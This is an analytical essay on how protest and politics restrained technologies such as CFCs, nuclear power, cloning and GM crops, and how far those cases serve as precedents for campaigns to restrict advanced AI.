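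Most of the people who drafted the Clean Air Act behind closed doors were not environmentalists. Two Senate aides changed "may" to "shall" in many places because they thought agencies used any discretion to delay. The law also let citizens sue the government if it failed to act. These provisions made the law much harder to reverse than Google's promise not to build weapons or Biden's executive order on AI.

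Earth Day does not deserve all the credit. Nixon signed the decade's first major environmental law on 1 January 1970, nearly four months before Earth Day, and local groups had campaigned against smog throughout the 1960s. But public concern did rise steeply, with the share of Americans who named protecting the environment as an important goal growing from about 1% in 1969 to 25% by May 1971. In a private poll for the White House that month, 45% wanted to shut down polluters even if many of their neighbours lost their jobs. Few polls about AI have asked people whether they would accept such a large sacrifice.

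*Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021) measures the effect of the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, by comparing places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry. Rain kept people at home but had nothing to do with their opinions, so the comparison separates the event's effect from the public mood. Ten to twenty years later, people in the rainier places supported environmental spending less, especially those who had been under 20 in 1970. The air there also contained more carbon monoxide. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference.

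These effects were small. One standard deviation more rain changed either outcome by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Hungerman and Moorthy also found more birth abnormalities in rainier places, but that effect was larger than the one on carbon monoxide, so dirtier air does not easily explain it. Their method can't measure whether Earth Day changed federal law, because the law applied to wet and dry places alike.

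### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Environmental groups publicised the warning, and some companies acted before the government did. SC Johnson, which makes household sprays, removed CFCs from its aerosols in 1975.

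CFC releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978). The federal ban on most CFC aerosols did not take effect until October 1978. Activists and worried shoppers deserve much of the credit for this early fall, but CFC aerosols were easy to give up because manufacturers could use other gases or a mechanical pump, and most customers would hardly notice.

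CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut the main CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously.

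DuPont was slow to accept the science. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study from Greenpeace, quotes the company as writing in early March 1988 that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, after an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

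Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think profit mattered too. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international ban would create a market for more expensive replacements that only DuPont and a few other companies were ready to make. The treaty was also a good deal for the United States, with one official estimate putting its benefits to Americans at about $3.5 trillion, largely from preventing skin cancer, and its costs at $21 billion.

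Activists therefore had some influence on the treaty, but less than on spray cans. In Britain, Friends of the Earth organised a boycott of CFC aerosols, and the British industry dropped its opposition to regulation before governments strengthened the treaty in 1990. Politics also helped produce the substitutes for CFCs, because DuPont searched for them only while it expected new rules.

Methyl bromide shows how much the substitutes mattered. This pesticide also destroys ozone, and the same treaty covers it, but American strawberry growers said they had nothing that worked as well. The United States obtained exemptions for them until 2016, about two decades after it stopped making CFCs.

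### Climate change

Carbon dioxide was a much harder problem. The United Nations set up a panel in 1988 to summarise climate science for governments, and it had published five full assessments by 2019. Over roughly the same period, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about 60%. Expert advice put climate change on every government's agenda but did not persuade them to do enough about it.

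Mass protests then began suddenly. Greta Thunberg, a Swedish schoolgirl, started a school strike in August 2018, and in September 2019 several million people joined strikes around the world. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests.

British policy changed within weeks, and the protests probably helped the net zero target become law sooner than it otherwise would have. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019. The next day the government's official advisers recommended reaching net zero emissions by 2050, and this was law by the end of June. Extinction Rebellion had wanted net zero by 2025. Ministers had asked for the advice in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion had blocked any bridges. The advisers could also build on the Climate Change Act of 2008, which Friends of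 the Earth had campaigned for and almost every MP had supported. The protests also led many councils to adopt earlier dates of their own.

It is also easier for governments to set a target in law than to meet it. Britain's emissions in 2024 were less than half their 1990 level, but most of the fall came before 2019, largely because power stations burned less coal. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the 2008 Climate Change Act if they returned to government.

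According to the organisers, 1.4 million people marched in Germany on the day in September 2019 that the government announced its climate plan, but the plan disappointed them. Young campaigners achieved more in court. In 2021 the constitutional court ruled that the law based on the plan left too much of the burden to later generations, and the government brought its net zero date forward from 2050 to 2045.

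Global emissions have continued to rise, and the comparison with CFCs helps explain why. A handful of companies made CFCs for a limited range of products, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. DuPont could profit from a ban by selling the replacement, but a coal company has no special advantage in selling solar panels. Rich countries could cut CFCs without asking much of poor ones, while a climate agreement has to include India and China, which reasonably want the growth that fossil fuels gave rich countries.

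These obstacles have shrunk as solar power and batteries have become cheap. Green politicians helped create the early subsidies that drove down their cost, though neither technology came from protest.

### How the environment became a party issue

American environmentalists also lost the support of one of the two parties. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* tracks this through opinion polls. In the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to think the government spent too little on the environment. That gap had closed by the end of the 1980s, but Gallup found gaps of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021 on similar questions. A 2021 survey of 17 rich countries found no significant gap between left and right in seven of them, while the American gap was almost twice as large as any other.

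AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies the future of AI, argues that this was not inevitable and resulted from particular decisions:

1. In the 1980s environmentalists worked closely with Al Gore, a Democratic congressman and later senator who held hearings on climate change, and did not try hard enough to find Republican allies of similar standing.
2. From 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies organised against climate policy. They found allies in conservative think tanks, several of which began to publish doubts about the science.
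3. In 1993 President Clinton and Gore, by then vice-president, proposed a tax on energy. It covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little carbon, and exempted favoured industries. The tax failed, and Republicans used it against Democrats in the 1994 elections, when they won the House for the first time in 40 years.
4. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. Gore then helped to negotiate exactly such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, and Clinton signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it.

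AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* adds that environmental groups later took liberal positions on unrelated subjects. This made them less welcome to conservatives who agreed with them about pollution.

Votes on clean water show most clearly how partisan environmental policy has become. In 1987 the House overrode Reagan's veto of a water bill by 401 votes to 26, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. In 2023 it voted on whether to override Biden's veto and scrap one of his water rules. The Washington Times (2023) reported that only 10 Democrats and one Republican broke with their parties. Climate policy now changes with the president. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Biden's large climate law of 2022 passed without a single Republican vote, and three years later a Republican Congress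 ended many of its subsidies.

AI Impacts also notes that Congress has passed fewer major environmental laws since the 1980s. That is weaker evidence, because Congress had less need for new laws once it had passed ones like the Clean Air Act.

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts that the partisan gap opened but disputes the study's explanation. It argues that the study blames the movement's choices but mostly describes what Gore and Clinton did, with little evidence that the movement made those choices. Its rival explanation is that in the 1990s politicians first proposed policies that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies, and those companies were powerful enough to bring a party over to their side.

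This rival explanation is plausible, but powerful industries do not always win over a party. In 1970 a Republican senator from Michigan, the home of the car industry, "voiced only nominal protest" against Muskie's bill and then voted for it, according to Time (1970). However, carmakers could fit a device to the exhaust and keep selling cars, while no device would have let coal companies keep selling as much coal. Australia, a major coal exporter, had a similar party fight and repealed its carbon tax in 2014. The conflict of interests probably made a hard fight likely whatever environmentalists did. But poorly designed proposals made it easier for Republicans to win that fight, and having a few prominent Republican allies might have kept the gap between the parties smaller.

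### Germany's exit from nuclear power

In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. The plant was never built. Opponents of nuclear power helped found the Green party in 1980. The Greens joined a coalition government in 1998 and negotiated a gradual phase-out of nuclear power. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives, which was expected to earn their owners tens of billions of euros in extra profit.

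The Fukushima disaster in Japan followed in March 2011. Merkel suspended the extension within days. Later that month some 200,000 people marched in German cities, and the next day the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that Merkel's party had governed for nearly 60 years. In June parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor. The last three shut down in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy much more expensive.

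Fukushima explains the timing of Germany's nuclear phase-out, but France and Britain kept their reactors after the same disaster. Germany differed because it had an anti-nuclear movement more than 30 years old and a party that could take Merkel's voters. The phase-out is one of the clearest cases of protest stopping a technology that governments and large companies wanted.

Closing the reactors may also have been a mistake, because nuclear power emits very little carbon dioxide and Germany was still burning coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how German power stations would have run if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from coal killed people. Even their highest estimate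 of the benefits of a lower accident risk and less nuclear waste was much smaller.

Defenders of the phase-out point out that Germany's emissions still fell as wind and solar power grew, but emissions would have fallen faster if the new wind and solar farms had replaced coal first. A better defence is that the Greens also promoted Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, whose generous payments for solar power helped make panels cheap worldwide. The movement that closed the reactors may therefore have prevented more emissions than it caused, but it could have supported solar power without closing them.

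### The balloon that never flew

SCoPEx was a planned Harvard experiment on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. The researchers wanted to test a balloon and its equipment over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. A later flight might have released up to two kilograms of chalk dust.

In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter demanding that the project stop. They warned of catastrophic side effects from large-scale use of the technology, and said that research into it would weaken the will to cut emissions. They also complained that nobody had consulted them. About five weeks later Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden.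 The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The timing and the committee's stated reason suggest that the letter stopped the flight. Opponents did not need a mass movement, because a university with an advisory committee and a reputation to protect is far easier to stop than an industry. The evidence that opposition ended SPICE, a British balloon experiment, is weaker. More than 50 groups had objected before it ended in 2012, but its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

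Critics of the decision on SCoPEx say the flight would have been harmless and could have helped scientists learn whether geoengineering is dangerous. The objectors were more worried about where the research would lead, and a balloon flight could not have resolved that concern. Work on geoengineering has continued without Harvard. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research that includes small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a private company that wants to sell governments a way to cool the planet, raised $60 million from investors.

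## How were cloning and genetic engineering restrained, and did protest do it?

Scientists set the first limits on genetic engineering, politicians outlawed human cloning, and campaigners and supermarkets kept genetically modified crops out of most of Europe. Protest had much more to do with the restrictions on crops than with those on cloning. The limits on genetic engineering began in July 1974, when a group of American biologists asked their own profession to stop some of its most exciting experiments, and the profession agreed. Harvard's geoengineers, by contrast, gave up their balloon flight after other people objected to it.

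### The scientists who stopped themselves

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz was interested in growing the virus's genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack later compared the situation to the time before Hiroshima. In 1974 Berg chaired the committee that called for a worldwide halt to certain experiments.

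The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only the usual precautions of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating, drinking or smoking. The most dangerous ones needed airlocks, filtered air and showers on the way out. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and would put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main medical research agency, issued guidelines based largely on this agreement. The guidelines set four levels of containment, from P1 to P4.

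The biologists had acted before anyone was hurt, which is rare, but they had also decided for themselves what the danger was. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy "in private". *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the organisers kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda, and that the meeting did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which farmers later carried out with crops. Shortly before the meeting, a man from Wisconsin wrote to ask Berg whether scientists would soon be producing human beings in laboratories. According to Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Berg replied that the conference was not about that.

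There is a reasonable case for Asilomar's narrow focus. Twenty-five years later, one of the four non-scientists who had taken part brought many of the conference's leaders back to discuss it. He recalls in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they concluded it had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. Biologists could agree in a few days on which experiments needed an airlock, but they would not have agreed that quickly on whether anyone should redesign human beings.

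The scientists also acted partly out of self-interest. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that they feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". Asilomar did not prevent that debate. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA ran frightening headlines after the conference, and Kennedy held his first hearings two months later.

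### A jury in Cambridge

The angriest local dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists thought this was too dangerous in a crowded city. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how worried scientists invited a city councillor to a university meeting on the plan, and how a newspaper article called "Biohazards at Harvard" then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. At the public hearings he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

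On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a board of citizens to review the experiments. City of Cambridge (1976) records how the city manager, James Sullivan, decided whom to appoint. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral people because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and he thought few people who knew the subject had an open mind.

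Sullivan instead picked residents from different walks of life, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor, an infectious disease doctor and a nun who worked at a hospital. A modern citizens' assembly would have chosen its members by lottery. Not all of Sullivan's choices were neutral, since the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky was close to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had campaigned against the laboratory.

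The board worked like a jury, hearing about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberating for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* and Cambridge Day. It met twice a week for about four months. In January 1977 it decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The next month the council enacted nearly all its recommendations. The city banned P4 work and created a permanent committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

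The board spent a hundred hours hearing and discussing evidence, far more than most elected politicians can give to a single technical question. Its success is good evidence that laypeople can judge a scientific dispute if they have enough time and hear both sides. But Sullivan had asked only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, and the board said that the "philosophical issues" were outside its remit. The citizens therefore had a say on a question almost as narrow as the one at Asilomar.

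Some scientists resented even this much control. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. But companies came to like the rules. Managers at the biotechnology firm Biogen, looking for a site in 1980, noted that Cambridge had already had its fight, while nobody knew what neighbouring towns would do. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville after 200 worried residents came to a meeting. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research.

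Congress never passed a law regulating genetic engineering research. Kennedy's bill for a national commission died in a House committee, and the governor of New York vetoed a restrictive state bill after biologists lobbied him hard, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as experiments suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. Public protest led to somewhat more careful research in a few cities, but scientists wrote most of the rules and later loosened them.

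### Who stopped human cloning?

In March 1977 protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences meeting on recombinant DNA and chanted "We shall not be cloned". Many molecular biologists thought such critics were confusing splicing genes into bacteria with copying people, but Brandt shows that scientists had themselves raised the idea of human cloning in public. Around 1960 the geneticist Hermann Muller had argued that society would benefit from several copies of an Einstein or a Lincoln. In 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, told Congress that human cloning was too important to leave to scientists and doctors.

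Cloning a person became a realistic prospect in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell, and had used 277 such eggs to get one live lamb. Politicians reacted very quickly:

- In the United States, President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning within two weeks and asked private laboratories to hold off too.
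- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union, opened a protocol for signature in January 1998. It prohibits creating a human being who is genetically identical to another, living or dead, but binds only the countries that ratify it.
- Japan passed a ban in 2000. Britain followed in 2001, less than three weeks after an anti-abortion group persuaded a court that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones.

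Marches did not prompt these governments to act. The people who campaigned against cloning were mostly bishops, bioethicists, doctors and leaders of small organisations, and they had very different reasons. The Catholic Church objected to making and destroying embryos. Feminist health campaigners worried that researchers would exploit women for their eggs. Some disability activists feared a society that selected children for specified traits. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, opposed human cloning because so many cloned animals died young or were born deformed.

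Opponents of human cloning also had the public on their side. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88% of Americans said it was morally wrong. The restraint came from an agreement among elites, which widespread public revulsion supported. Hardly any politician could lose votes by banning cloning, so opponents did not need to build a mass movement.

Germany is a partial exception, because it banned human cloning in 1990, seven years before Dolly. Feminists, environmentalists and opponents of nuclear power had made genetic engineering a major political issue there in the 1980s, and memories of Nazi eugenics made it more contentious. These movements probably helped bring about the ban. In most other countries, campaigners contributed mainly through decades of argument that made people uneasy about cloning before it was possible.

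### How a wider ban cost campaigners a treaty

The agreement covered only reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a baby. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from a cloned embryo after a few days instead of putting it in a womb. They hoped to grow tissue that a patient's body would not reject. People who believe that an embryo has a right to life consider research cloning worse than reproductive cloning, because the embryo always dies. Patients' groups wanted the research to continue, and the actor Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed, spoke for it in the Senate.

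Although almost everyone in the debate wanted a ban on cloning babies, the United States still has no federal law against it because Congress deadlocked over research cloning. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban both reproductive and research cloning, but the Senate never agreed. Opponents of all cloning would not settle for a ban on reproductive cloning alone.

The same thing happened at the United Nations. A proposal for a treaty against reproductive cloning had general support when it was introduced in 2001. The Bush administration and its allies wanted to ban research cloning as well, but Britain and others refused to give it up. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. United Nations (2005) lists another 36 countries as absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for the declaration.

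The non-binding UN declaration asks countries to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain, China and India voted against it, though all three opposed reproductive cloning. So did Norway, which had banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home but wanted a text that everyone could accept. Singapore's representative said that countries still agreed unanimously on banning reproductive cloning and that others had "hijacked" the effort. The Bush administration called the vote a victory, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. But supporters of a total ban had given up a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, which everybody opposed.

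The restraint has held anyway. A company run by a religious sect, the Raelians, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human since. Research cloning also became less important after 2006, when Japanese scientists found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells.

### Europe turns against modified crops

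Genetically modified (GM) crops caused little controversy in Europe at first. Two British supermarket chains sold purée from GM tomatoes between 1995 and 1997 without incident, according to The Conversation's *GM foods big biotech is quietly winning the war*. The tins were clearly labelled, so shoppers who objected could buy another brand.

Soya was different because American exporters mixed GM beans with ordinary ones, and soya is in so many processed foods that shoppers could not easily avoid it. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* reports that a spokeswoman for Monsanto, which had developed the beans, told British campaigners that people would have them "whether they like it or not". Her remark supported her opponents' argument that GM food was being sold to people without their consent.

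The beans also arrived at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, after years of assuring the public that it was safe. Dolly was announced eleven months later. Both events made official reassurance about food and biology harder to believe, though neither involved GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

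Environmental, consumer, farming and religious groups made use of this mood. They relied on small groups of activists rather than enormous marches. These activists blocked ships, handed out leaflets at supermarkets and pulled up trial crops, often in secret. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Sabotage made trials more expensive, but companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer expect to sell.

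Monsanto answered with a £1 million advertising campaign in Britain. The campaign happened to begin just as Prince Charles published an article saying that genetic modification belonged to God alone, according to The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*. The supermarket chain Iceland had already dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and most of its large rivals followed within about a year. GM soya saved farmers work but gave shoppers no noticeable benefit, so supermarkets could please their customers by switching suppliers and lose little.

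### A moratorium that nobody could declare

Governments were moving in the same direction. Several banned individual crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 France and Greece led a call for no more approvals until there were stricter rules. Italy, Denmark and Luxembourg joined them. Ministers voted on new crops by qualified majority, with more votes for larger countries. Approval took 62 of the 87 votes, so 26 were enough to block it, and these five countries had 30:

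| Country | Votes |
|---|---|
| France | 10 |
| Italy | 10 |
| Greece | 5 |
| Denmark | 3 |
| Luxembourg | 2 |

European law still required governments to consider each application, so they could not announce that they would refuse them all. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the halt in approvals a de facto moratorium but added that "legally speaking, we can't call it that", according to The Irish Times' *EU to bring in moratorium on the approval of new GM foods*. The European Commission could approve a crop when ministers were deadlocked, but did not do so for new GM foods until May 2004, when it allowed a pest-resistant sweetcorn. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules.

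The end of the moratorium changed little on farms. By 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Campaigners were much more successful at keeping GM crops out of Europe's fields and shops than out of its animal feed, which still includes a great deal of imported GM soya.

Protest probably made a large difference. The same companies sold the same crops in America with far less trouble, and European campaigners had worked on the issue since the 1980s, so they were ready when mad cow disease frightened people. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protest raised the chance of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. This range is one person's judgement. Its author, who has taken part in AI protests, corrected the definition after a reader pointed out that it treated the moratorium as certain once people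 protested.

The campaigners also had advantages they did not create. Green parties were in government in France and Germany by 1999, and the voting rules let a few countries block approvals for everyone. Without those advantages, handing out the same leaflets and uprooting the same crops might have achieved much less.

### Were the opponents of GM crops wrong?

The protesters were almost certainly wrong about food safety. In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed the research and found no evidence that GM foods on the market were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. A 2014 analysis of 147 studies found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%. The British writer Mark Lynas, who had helped destroy trial crops in the 1990s, apologised publicly in 2013 and said he had not read the science.

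Well-fed Europeans lost little by avoiding GM food, but the fear spread to people who had less to eat. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused GM maize that America offered as aid. Its government cited the risk to health, and also worried about losing exports to Europe.

The opponents had better arguments about other things. British government trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in fields of the ordinary crops, because farmers could spray stronger weedkillers on the GM ones. GM maize was the exception, with more weeds and insects than ordinary maize. People could also object to a few companies owning patents on seeds, or to having no choice about what they ate, without getting the biology wrong. Labels would have given people that choice without keeping the crops out of the fields.

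In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted looser rules for some gene-edited plants. Its *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the change as a way to develop crops that withstand pests and a changing climate. Plants with only small changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional. Plants with larger changes, and those engineered to tolerate weedkillers, will stay under the old rules.

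### Why cloning was the easiest to stop

Reproductive cloning had very few potential customers. Infertile couples could already use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and a clinic that offered cloning would have faced ruinous lawsuits over the likely deaths and deformities. When governments banned it, no large industry lost money and hardly any scientists had to change their work. By contrast, Monsanto had spent heavily on genetically engineered seeds, and university biologists had built careers on recombinant DNA.

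Cloning was also useless to armies, although scientists in the early 1970s had worried that a dictator might clone soldiers. A cloned soldier would take as long to grow up as anyone else and would still need training, so governments could ban cloning without fearing that a rival would gain an advantage. They had more reason to fear a rival's use of recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme, and the precautions agreed at Asilomar did nothing to prevent this.

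It also helped that few people were able to clone a human, though a small number of capable people is not always enough to restrain a technology. In 2015 Berg, Baltimore and other scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on changing human genes in ways that children would inherit. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Gene editing was cheap and worked well enough for one small team to ignore the consensus, whereas cloning a baby would have required many donated eggs, many surrogate mothers and a willingness to see most of the pregnancies fail.

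## How far do these cases carry over to AI?

Campaigners against AI cite many earlier restraints on technology as precedents. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that governments banned CFCs and blinding laser weapons by treaty, so they can ban superhuman AI too. Such a precedent is a useful guide for protesters only if protest helped to cause the outcome and AI resembles the older technology in the ways that mattered. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a weak precedent, since it owed more to the Red Cross and diplomats than to protest, and armies had plenty of other weapons to use instead.

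### Estimating what protest changed

The effect of a protest movement on some outcome is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(outcome with protest) − P(outcome without protest)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in 1996 Europe had a 60% chance of adopting a moratorium on GM crops by 1999 if campaigners acted as they did, and a 20% chance if they all stayed at home. Protest then raised the chance by 40 percentage points. The chance with protest can be below 100% even though the moratorium happened, just as a coin that landed heads could have landed tails.

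The 20% is a judgement, because nobody can rerun the 1990s without the campaigners. Evidence can only narrow the range. Americans accepted the same crops with much less trouble, which suggests a low figure, but America had no mad cow crisis and no Green ministers. Two people who agree on everything that happened could still choose very different figures. One who thinks the crisis and the ministers would probably have turned Europe against the crops anyway might say 45%, which cuts the effect to 15 points. Another who thinks shoppers would never have noticed the soya might say 5%, which raises the effect to 55 points.

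If protest raised the chance of the moratorium from 20% to 60%, and could only help, there is a two-in-three chance (40 divided by 60) that the moratorium would not have happened without it. The 40-point effect therefore does not mean that protest deserves 40% of the credit.

Forecasts have the same problem. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the campaign group ControlAI estimates that $50 million a year would give it a 10% chance of getting artificial superintelligence banned, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30%. The plan gives some of its reasoning, but one reader complained that the only support for the headline figure was a footnote attributing the probabilities "mostly" to "gut feeling". The 10% would also overstate ControlAI's effect if a ban might happen without it. For example, if the chance were 4% anyway, the money would add six percentage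 points.

### Estimates for eleven outcomes

*Efficacy of AI Activism: Have We Ever Said No?*, the source of the estimate for Europe's moratorium, gives similar ranges for ten other outcomes:

| Outcome | Effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Particular British climate policies, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| End of Harvard's balloon experiment | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
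| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| End of SPICE, the British balloon experiment | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's move | 5 to 15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear programme | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international ozone rules from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

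The author read about most of these cases for two to five hours each, then chose a range. These ranges are personal estimates, not margins of error calculated from a sample, as in an opinion poll. The author warns that some interpretations of the cases may be wrong and asks experts for corrections. The study contains at least one mistake, since it dates the Saami Council's letter to Harvard a year late. The figure for GM crops is more trustworthy because the author spent 70 to 80 hours on that case and surveyed six historians.

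Some of the outcomes are also vague. Reagan never accepted the Freeze campaign's proposal, so his "move towards a freeze" must mean his softer language and willingness to negotiate. A range of 20 to 40 points is reasonable for the two together, and may be low for the language alone.

For both nuclear weapons and CFCs, the author thought protest had less effect on treaties than on domestic politics. This pattern is more believable than the numbers, because a treaty needs several more things to go right. If the Freeze raised the chance of Reagan's shift by 30 percentage points, and the shift raised the chance of a treaty by 30 points, the Freeze raised the chance of a treaty by only 9 points (0.3 × 0.3), unless it also helped in some other way. The pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants an international ban on superintelligence.

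### Why history flatters protest

People remember successful movements more than failed ones. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, credits social movements with the abolition of slavery and votes for women, but also lists failures such as the campaign to prevent the invasion of Iraq. If 10 out of 100 movements succeed, and historians write about eight of the successes and two of the failures, their readers will see a success rate of 80% instead of 10%. *Efficacy of AI Activism* has this bias by design, because it selected technologies that people had protested against and societies had restrained. It is good evidence that restraint is possible, but it can't show how often protest works.

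Protest also tends to grow when governments are already changing policy. Politicians who take up an issue give campaigners hope, more people join in, and the resulting law then looks like the campaigners' work. New Zealand's government introduced a net zero bill in May 2019. About 170,000 New Zealanders, 3.5% of the population, joined a climate strike that September, and parliament passed the bill in November.

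Soule, McAdam and colleagues (1999), in *Protest Events*, looked for this problem in the American women's movement. They counted, by quarter, 101 events outside the political system, such as protests, and 318 within it from 1956 to 1979. They found little evidence that either kind affected the number of congressional hearings and votes on women's issues. Counting hearings and votes would miss a protest's effect on what a law said or what people thought. Other research has found effects. In Mississippi, counties with more civil rights activity later saw larger electoral gains by Black people.

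Campaigners sometimes get the order of events wrong. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a member of Social Change Lab writes that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition software had misidentified, forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, and Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020.

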